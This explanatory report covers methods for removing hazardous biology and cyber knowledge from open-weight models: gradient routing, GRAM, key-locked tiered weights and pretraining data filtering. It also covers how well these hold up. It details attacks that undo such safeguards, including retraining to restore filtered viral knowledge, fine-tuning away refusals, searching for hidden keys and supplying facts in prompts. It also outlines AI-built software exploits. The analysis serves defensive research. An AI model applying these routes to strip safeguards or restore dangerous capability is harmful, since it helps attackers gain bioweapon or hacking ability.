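A developer who could label every hazardous document could filter them all out, but classifiers miss some, and hazardous passages also appear in documents on other subjects. A filtered model learns from whatever the filter misses. Gradient routing may do better because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption, in which unlabelled text on a subject mostly trains the parameters already reserved for that subject.

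While training a model with 303 million parameters, researchers directed updates for the single token "California" to one position in the model's internal state. The tokens that later aligned most closely with that position included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not directed updates for any of those.

Their explanation has three steps. First, labelled text creates useful features in the reserved part. Second, the model uses those features on related unlabelled text, so its predictions there are already fairly good. Third, the remaining error is small, so training does little to push the rest of the model to learn the same features. Chameleon's output columns likewise hardly changed in training when a prediction was already right.

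This works only if the reserved part is switched on when the model reads unlabelled text. An older design called DEMix gives each subject its own expert and uses only that expert for text on the subject. Cloud and colleagues tested it on children's stories, with stories about trees and forests as the unwanted subject. When some of those stories had no label, they went to the ordinary expert, which learned about trees from them, so deleting the tree expert achieved nothing. Gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did whenever labels were missing, though it also made the model worse at other stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best.

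Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled on purpose and defined

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens that the SGTM model read

To get the top number, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish, and looked up which amount gave the same Spanish loss. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After excision, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens, so

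leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

About 150 unlabelled tokens had the effect of one. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. A filtered model has a leakage of 1 by definition, because it learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

To see which parameters were learning, Shilov and colleagues compared the size of the gradients in each part of the model, relative to the size of its parameters. Unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the removable part, as absorption predicts. But the permanent part's gradients were only slightly smaller for Spanish than for English, so if size were all that mattered, that part should have learned Spanish much faster than it did. They suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, and leave this to later research.

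Spanish and English are unusually easy to separate because they share few words, so a model can recognize which language it is reading almost at once. A paper on viral evolution, however, uses the same English, statistics and cell biology as many harmless papers. The Wikipedia test is closer to this kind of overlap, but Shilov and colleagues give no leakage figure for it.

### A removable module for each subject

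The 2026 method GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) tests absorption on scientific subjects and in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted one training run to produce several versions of a model, each with a different set of sensitive subjects. They keep the usual MLP block in every layer, call it the core, and add one small MLP for each subject. The block's output is

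h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where h is the incoming state, E₁ is the core, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router that learns where to send each token. During training, the label on the text decides which modules are on.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. The module learns from every batch, while the core and other shared parameters, including attention, learn from only some of them (half in the main experiment). Letting the shared parameters learn from more batches makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the model after the developer removes the module. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is also on in a fifth of the batches so that the core learns to work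 with or without a module.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had a module of 49 million parameters and about 40 million tokens of training text, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that the model couldn't do better on virology just by learning what a paper looks like.

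### What a compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train an ordinary model on all the text and record how its loss on each subject falls. The compute ratio of another model is the share of that training run after which the ordinary model had reached the same loss:

compute ratio = step at which the ordinary model had this loss / step at which it reached its final loss

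Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology ends at 2.5, having passed 2.7 at step 6,000. If a model without its virology module has a loss of 2.7, its compute ratio is 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one. (These losses are invented for illustration.)

Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general English and general science, which even a perfectly filtered model learns, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model has 60% of the ordinary model's knowledge of virology. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, filtered models had an average ratio of 0.78 on topics absent from their training data. The most useful comparison is therefore with a filtered model, since zero is not a realistic target.

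With complete labels, GRAM and filtering gave about the same results in the 800-million-parameter test, both on subjects the model was supposed to keep and on those it was supposed to lose. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one. The modules could also be combined, so four of them give 16 possible versions.

The methods gave different results when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. The filtered models treated unlabelled text as general text and learned from it, so their average ratio on the unwanted subjects was 0.85. In GRAM, unlabelled text passed through the core and all the modules and could update any of them. After the researchers removed the modules, the ratio was 0.60. This is the best evidence so far that absorption works on technical subjects written in the same language as the rest of the training text, though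 Roland and colleagues say the mechanism still needs direct investigation.

### Relearning in larger models

Roland and colleagues also retrained the models on the subjects they had removed. In the stories experiment, the ratio for the unwanted topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost complete recovery, with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The 800-million-parameter models showed a similar pattern.

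The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and with both methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's as size increased. A likely reason is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach them. Larger models learn more that is specific to a subject, so they lose more when text on that subject is missing. The trend is encouraging for using the method on large models, but the researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above, and GRAM's result for the subject it was meant to keep was an outlier at 5 billion.

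Larger models also seemed more resistant to relearning, but this partly reflects the design of the test. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, while the original training text grew with the model. From the sizes given, that is about a fifth of the virology text the smallest model had seen, but only 0.2% of what the largest had seen. Roland and colleagues say that this budget represents a limited attacker, and that one with much more data should be able to recover part of the subject even from a filtered model. Half a million tokens is perhaps a hundred scientific papers, so a serious attacker could easily collect more. The Wikipedia experiment allowed far more retraining, but on a much smaller model.

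### Removing modules before an open release

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM mainly for models behind an interface, where a provider can switch on the virology module for approved customers. They add that developers could remove the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights, which would withhold those modules entirely.

They also tried a simpler method, which was to train an ordinary model on general text only, freeze it, and then train a separate low-rank adapter for each sensitive subject. With complete labels, this worked about as well as GRAM. In a test on smaller models, the results depended mostly on the training procedure and very little on whether the removable parts were small MLPs or adapters.

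A developer with good labels could therefore train a model on filtered text, publish it, and keep the adapters private. The published file would be an ordinary filtered model, with the same protection against relearning. The developer would also have a private version with the sensitive knowledge, for much less than the cost of training a second model. GRAM offers the public additional protection only if the labels are incomplete. With half the labels missing, the adapter method scored 0.85, no better than filtering.

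In either case, leaking the removed parts would undo the removal, as it would with REX's deleted experts. One of the 49-million-parameter modules would be only about 100 megabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter.

### Publishing every weight but not their order

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes *Tiered Language Models*. The developer publishes all of a model's weights and withholds only a secret key, which lists how to rearrange about 5% of them, so there is no separate file of parameters to protect. As published, the weights work as an ordinary public model. Someone with the key can swap the listed parts to give the model additional capabilities.

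The method has three stages:

1. The developer generates a random key. It lists pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP neurons, with the two members of each pair in different layers. Using the key means exchanging the members of every pair.
2. The developer trains both arrangements on the same public text. The swappable parameters learn only from the keyed arrangement, while the remaining 95% learn from both. Since the public arrangement can't adjust the swappable parameters to its own needs, training pushes it to rely on the others.
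3. The developer trains the keyed arrangement on the private data and changes only the swappable parameters. A penalty discourages changes that would affect the public model.

The third stage minimizes

L = L_private + β · KL(P_before ‖ P_after)

L_private is the keyed model's loss on the private data. The KL term measures how far the public model's predictions have moved since this stage began, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

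El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish from private text, while the public arrangement showed no improvement in Spanish. The smaller model memorized 400 invented biographies, recalling all of them with the key and none without it. Two-arrangement training can add as little as 5% to pretraining compute, and the public model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to reach the same loss. The larger model's key is 13 kilobytes.

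This is suppression under the earlier distinction, because the published files contain the parameters that support the private capability. The developer withholds only the key needed to use them. Protection therefore depends on whether an attacker can work out the key or do without it. The researchers ran three tests of this with the biographies.

In the first, an attacker without the key trained the public model on half of the biographies. None of the other half came back, even after 100 passes through the training half. If it had been easy to reach, some of it should have come back, as happened when Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on related facts. The model also learned the training half no faster than models that had never seen any of the biographies. This is a good result, but the researchers had added the biographies by fine-tuning, and in Deeb and Roger's tests some unlearning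 methods also held up much better on facts added that way.

The second test gave the attacker part of the key. Accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, and then rose steeply. An attacker who recovers a few correct swaps therefore wouldn't notice an improvement in the model's answers. But the researchers chose the known swaps at random and measured only whether the answers were right. They did not test an attacker who searches for the key by watching smaller changes in the model's loss. Such a search might not need private data. The keyed model also learned ordinary English in the second stage, so the correct arrangement should predict ordinary text well.

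In the third test, the attacker looked for swappable parameters by their size, since the private training had left traces in them. A simple threshold identified them with an F1 score of about 54%. F1 combines the share of identified parameters that are actually swappable with the share of all swappable parameters that the attacker found. This narrows the search but does not reveal which parameters belong together, and the number of possible pairings is enormous.

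El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof of security and tried only a few attacks. These gaps matter more for a tiered model than for one with a module removed. If the module is missing, an attacker has to retrain the model on the subject using other text. Every copy of a tiered model already contains the private knowledge, and people can keep trying new attacks on it for years. A leaked key would unlock all those copies, and the developer could not change the key. For hazardous biology, leaving the parameters out is clearly the safer choice.

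### From lower loss to less hazardous capability

The tests of gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM all measured loss on text about a subject. Loss is sensitive and works for small models, and Roland and colleagues cite research showing that it predicts performance on many tasks. However, a few very bad predictions could raise the average loss while most of the knowledge remained. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that SGTM had made the model worse at biology text across a broad range of tokens.

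But they also write that their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the experiments don't show whether the change in loss reflects a change in hazardous knowledge. The loss is even weaker evidence of a change in skill. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from papers about security, networks and operating systems. A model that predicts such papers badly but is good at programming might still be able to find and exploit a software flaw.

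The models were also small and simple compared with the open models that developers now publish. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues didn't try a mixture-of-experts design. Jin and colleagues tested REX on mixture-of-experts models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. Results improved with size in both the leakage and the GRAM experiments, which is encouraging, but larger models can also learn more from each example, so the little that does leak into the permanent part may teach them more.

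Routing doesn't remove the overlap between hazardous and useful subjects either. Cloud and colleagues hope that gradient routing will remove capabilities more precisely than filtering does, but accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm another that depends on it. The 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment is an example of such harm. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to users who supply the missing facts in the prompt.

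The experiments also don't cover the training that follows pretraining, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and often use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the developer keeps the modules attached during this stage, examples that involve biology could teach the shared layers some of what the modules were supposed to hold, unless the developer routes those updates too. If the developer removes the modules first, it has to train the public and private versions separately from then on.

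None of the four papers describes a production model built this way. Roland and colleagues expect that adding GRAM to a production system would take considerable work, and that leading developers may not want the extra complexity. The developer would also have to choose which subjects to make removable before pretraining, the most expensive stage, and so before it can test how dangerous the finished model is.

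## Biological capability: leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM are unnecessary if a developer doesn't need a private version of the model that has the hazardous knowledge. The developer can instead filter documents containing that knowledge out of the training data, so there is no separate module that could leak.

Biology is better suited to data filtering than most subjects. Much of the concern is about specialist knowledge from a fairly small body of technical papers, whose distinctive vocabulary lets software find many of them before training. This knowledge also consists largely of experimental results. If a model has never read about an experiment, it can't easily deduce how a particular change affected a particular virus, though it may use related work to infer some of what is missing.

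*Deep Ignorance* contrasts filtering out biological knowledge with filtering to change behaviour. Two other teams had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from their training data, but even after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than unfiltered ones. The paper suggests that a model needs no precise facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and comes from few documents. This conjecture would explain why filtering has worked better for biology.

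### How the filter worked

The *Deep Ignorance* team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Its filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist. The team compiled the list by having a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget data. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, as about 92% did.
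2. A small text classifier examines the rest and rejects those that appear to contain hazardous material. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, some of them labelled by experts.

Looking up words takes little computation, and the classifier has to read fewer than a tenth of the documents. The team estimates that the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

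The models trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a separate phase with more instructive and specialist text. The team compared a strong and a weak version of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

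The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged in the final phase. Neither version used the classifier in the main phase, so both probably also discarded a lot of harmless text. The team had decided to remove too much rather than too little.

### What the filtered models knew

The team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored just over 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores nearly as well, at 46%, so the team built two stricter tests. One keeps the 868 questions that other language models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the options together.

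On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles internal states on the unwanted subject. The team saw no overall loss outside biology across MMLU (leaving out four biology and medical topics) and three tests of common sense and reading.

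The team also had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with errors, then mixed the false versions into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that even inaccurate text made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

### Retraining the filtered models

In the main relearning test, the team trained each model on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning far better than the models with other defences. Earlier work had undone such defences within several hundred steps, and the team estimates a more than tenfold improvement. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

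Ten thousand steps is still not many for someone who already has the equipment and code to run a few hundred, as the team acknowledges. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented processor time, and less than $100 in any case. The usual estimate of training compute agrees with this:

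6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about nine hours on one H200 processor running at 40% of its peak speed. Maiwald and colleagues treat this as the compute needed to undo the filter, but *Deep Ignorance* describes the models as still resistant when the test ended. Fully undoing the filter could take several times as much compute and still be feasible for a small group.

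Data may be harder to get than computing power. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and *Deep Ignorance* predicts that collecting truly hazardous material would be harder. The $200,000 also paid for the exam questions and for subjects other than biology, though, and the papers in the biology forget data are much cheaper to collect than expert questions are to write. The obstacle is more serious for unpublished material.

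### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions generated from the abstracts of biology papers, which a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A search tool could supply such passages automatically.

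Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with processing the subject, not just recalling it, so models treated with it did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering also gave better protection against some other attacks. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the relevant passages, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do.

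The team points out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This objection is reasonable when one abstract contains the answer, but weaker when the user needs help understanding and comparing many papers and working out what to do after a failed experiment. The 1,000 questions test only the simple case, so they don't show how close a filtered model with a library of papers would come to an unfiltered one on harder work.

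A provider that serves a model through an interface can make use of this weakness by offering everyone a filtered model and connecting it to a restricted library only for approved researchers. A developer that releases the weights doesn't have this control, because recipients can connect the model to any library they choose.

### OpenAI's filtering and worst-case tests

Developers of open language models commonly filter their training data. Maiwald and colleagues cite Llama 3 and Gemma 3 as examples. But *Deep Ignorance* found in 2025 that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how thorough the filtering was.

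*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content in gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. The company also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether this cut made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs about as well on general benchmarks but had no such cut. They first trained both models to stop refusing. The two did about equally well in biology, so the cut had no substantial effect. This is unsurprising because the important facts in a large dataset probably appear many times, and half the documents may be enough to learn them. We can learn little about the other filters from this comparison, because the paper does not identify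 them as a difference between the models.

OpenAI's researchers then tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, assuming a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They also found that further training could bring the refusal rate close to zero without reducing the model's abilities.

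On one internal biology test, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model available only through an interface. It scored lower than o3 on the others, and it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The cyber version also scored below o3.

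OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI defines this as being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as high as gpt-oss or nearly as high.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing open models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

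Another drawback of comparing a model with existing ones is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could each pass the test while the total keeps growing. Developers also cannot carry the result over to later models, because it applies only to gpt-oss as measured against its competitors in mid-2025.

### Filtering DNA and protein models

Some open-weight models learn from biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2 learns from DNA and can predict the effects of genetic changes or generate new sequences. It was trained on nine trillion DNA base pairs, according to the abstract of *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Arc Institute, which led the work, reports in *AI can now model and design the genetic code* that it left out pathogens of humans and other complex organisms. NVIDIA, its partner, describes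 what was left out more specifically as viruses of eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants.

ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without sequences unique to viruses or sequences on an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. Filtering protein sequences is easier than filtering text because public databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from.

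Two studies in 2025 tested whether outsiders could restore the knowledge left out of Evo 2's training data, both using the seven-billion-parameter version. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained the model further on groups of related viruses and tested it on a relative they had left out. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting a sequence. Perplexity on an unseen species from the same genus fell to the level of harmless DNA within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one H100 processor.

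Training helped less with more distant relatives. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on an unseen genus by about 20%, but perplexity stayed above the harmless level. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker therefore needs data on fairly close relatives of an excluded species, though not on every excluded species.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model ranks mutations by their measured effects on viral proteins. They used a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. Training for about 29 processor-hours raised Evo 2's average from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM-2, an earlier protein model trained without this kind of exclusion. Both of these last two scores are low, so the ability that the filter removed and retraining restored was weak.

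Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 without retraining Evo 2, by fitting a linear probe to its internal states. They conclude that the model had learned something relevant despite the filter. But the probe was trained on measured mutations, so some of the score may come from those examples. They also fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, a language model with no special training on DNA, and Evo 2 scored only 53% higher than Llama. That puts Llama at about 0.10, so roughly two-thirds of the result required no genome model. They describe the correlations as modest and not readily exploitable.

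In the other study, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. Median perplexity on 12 unseen viruses fell from 3.83 to 3.55. As a control, they trained another copy on viruses that infect bacteria, and its median perplexity on the 12 viruses fell to 3.73. The difference between the two copies was not statistically significant.

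The retrained model also gained some ability to predict which mutations would help a virus absent from its training data escape immunity. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A specialized public tool scored 0.8, so an attacker would do better to use that tool than Evo 2 for this task. Black and colleagues tested only prediction, not whether retraining restored the ability to generate viral sequences.

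### Comparing models with and without the filter

Neither study had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could measure how much ability the filter had removed or what share of it came back. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training their own protein models on data with and without viral proteins. The models used the ESM-2 design and had from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data.

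The filter mainly affected viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, rank correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it. The filter removed more capability from larger models, as Roland and colleagues also found with GRAM. Most of the loss was in one virus family that the unfiltered models predicted particularly well, and the measured loss for several other families was close to zero.

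Training the filtered models on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. The table shows how much computation they needed to match unfiltered models at predicting viral proteins, for the group of viruses that took longest. The last column compares that amount with the original training, using the same estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Operations to recover | Approximate cost | Share of original training |
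|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ | $1 | 0.1–0.2% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ | $14–15 | 0.3–0.4% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ | $47–79 | 0.2–0.4% |

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. That depends on whether the share in the last column keeps rising, but it hardly changed between the two larger models. If it stayed at 0.4%, restoring a model that cost $10 million to train would cost about $40,000. Knowledge of the proteins of greatest concern also came back sooner. In the 650-million-parameter model, restoring it for proteins from recognized dangerous pathogens took less than half as much computing power as for the slowest group.

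More encouragingly for developers, when the filter removed only some families of viruses, the loss was mostly confined to those families, so the models had not compensated by generalizing from the others. An attacker would therefore need the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues take this as support for controlling access to the most sensitive sequences, although most of the relevant data is already public.

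They trained each model only once and used a single design, which makes the trend with size somewhat less certain. Even so, their results are the clearest evidence on what filtering achieves in biological models, because they compared filtered models with otherwise identical unfiltered ones.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

None of these tests shows whether a model helps anyone carry out laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this question with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no language models. The other 77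 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without access. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for a DNA assembly task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

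So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with the models also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

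The trial does not show that the models of 2026 help novices as little as the models it tested. Those models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They expect people to get better at using such models, and mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors when analysing sequences. The laboratory was also fully equipped, so the trial did not test whether the models help people obtain materials or set up a workspace.

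The result also limits what filtering could have achieved in this setting, because a filter can't remove more help than the model was giving. Much of the difficulty lay in manual technique, which people learn by watching and practising. Missing knowledge may be a larger share of the problem for trained biologists, who already have that technique, but the trial did not include them.

### What a developer can claim after filtering

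After filtering, a developer can reasonably claim the model has learned much less about the chosen subject, provided the developer checks whether the model is using shortcuts on tests, such as picking the longest answer. The developer can also report how much retraining the model withstood, what data was used and what the retraining cost. If it trained an unfiltered model for comparison, it can report how much ability the filter removed. Few companies will want to train a second full-size model for this, but pairs of smaller models at several sizes would at least show the trend.

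The developer can't claim that the model is unable to help with hazardous biology, because recipients can supply documents or train it further. It also can't equate a lower benchmark score with a lower risk of an attack. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects protein models' scores to real harm, and Hong and colleagues found a similar gap between how language models score on tests and how useful they are in a laboratory.

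Filtering also hinders legitimate biology. Black and colleagues give the example of vaccine design, which has to move quickly in an epidemic. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of virus​es* describes LucaVirus, a virus-specific model, and says that technical and biosafety problems had limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology. A narrow exclusion can spare some useful work. Evo 2's training data kept the viruses that infect bacteria, and Arc Institute's one-year progress report, *Evo 2*, describes how researchers used the model to design such a virus, an approach that could help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Keyword filters for language models are less precise, though REX's removal of experts also considerably damaged capability in ordinary biology.

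Legitimate researchers can reverse the filter as easily as attackers can. A virology laboratory that needs the missing ability can retrain a protein model for less than $80, or give a language model the relevant papers. A filter that is harder to undo would protect better against misuse, but it would also hinder these researchers more unless the developer gave them a separate version. Current filters mainly prevent people who lack the data or skill to restore the knowledge from getting a downloaded model to answer specialist questions from memory.

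## Cyber capability: a skill that rests on general programming ability

Like virology, breaking into a computer system takes some specialist knowledge, but most of the work is reading code, running programs, finding out why something failed and trying again. People download open-weight models for these abilities, so a model without them would hardly be worth releasing.

### What it takes to find and exploit a flaw

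*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested one of its Claude models in spring 2026. The testers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. If it needed more information, it added debugging code and ran the program again. At the end, it either reported that it had found nothing or described the flaw and supplied an exploit, a working demonstration of how to abuse it.

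One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP, one of the basic protocols of the internet. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that the other computer has acknowledged. The code checked where each acknowledged range ended but not where it started, which was normally harmless. A second mistake could make the system write to an invalid address, but only if the start of the range was both below one number and above a larger one. This was possible because the numbers have only 32 bits and wrap around, so a value far outside the normal range could pass both comparisons.

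To find this flaw, a model has to know a networking standard proposed in 1996, how a linked list works and what happens when an integer overflows. Programmers learn all of this for ordinary work. The hard part was noticing that two small mistakes could combine, and there is no set of hazardous documents that a developer could filter out to keep a model from noticing this.

Other skills used in an attack are just as hard to separate from legitimate work. A model needs to spot mistakes in code to be a good code reviewer, and it needs to run programs and interpret their errors to be a good programming assistant. A developer could skip the training that teaches a model to use tools over many steps, but outsiders could do that training themselves with ordinary programming exercises and no security data. The program that starts the model and gives it tools isn't in the weights, so anyone can write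 their own.

Security knowledge is a better candidate for withholding, because a filter could look for the literature on it. This knowledge includes the known types of flaw, the protections built into modern systems and the ways around them. But a user can supply that literature in the prompt, as with biology. A model that has never read about memory errors may also write more of them into its own code.

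The most specialized part is turning a flaw into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) divides this into two stages. The attacker first turns a flaw into a primitive, a small reusable ability such as writing to a chosen place in memory, and then combines several primitives. Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could do both. However, a model that finds a flaw can't always exploit it. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

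### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. They write that this ability "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more attempts. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws,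 which it could not have recalled from its training data.

Outsiders can check only part of this. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept the details private and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them so that it could later prove it had those details. Hired security experts reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

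The statement about training also doesn't establish how much filtering the training data could reduce the skill. A model that gets no special training in attacks has probably still read many bug reports, security patches and published exploits, because these are common on the public internet. If Anthropic's account is right, general training was enough to produce the skill, but the skill may depend on security material in the training data. Testing this would require training a second model of similar ability without that material.

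### What happened when Anthropic avoided cyber training

*Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a more deliberate restriction, in which Anthropic avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with the earlier Opus 4.8. This is milder than filtering out everything about security, but it tests whether a developer can hold back a model's cyber skill by not training for it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports the results below, all from models run without their safeguards. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview.

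| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 produced six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had kept cyber tasks out of both models' training. Anthropic attributes the improvement to Opus 5 being more capable in general.

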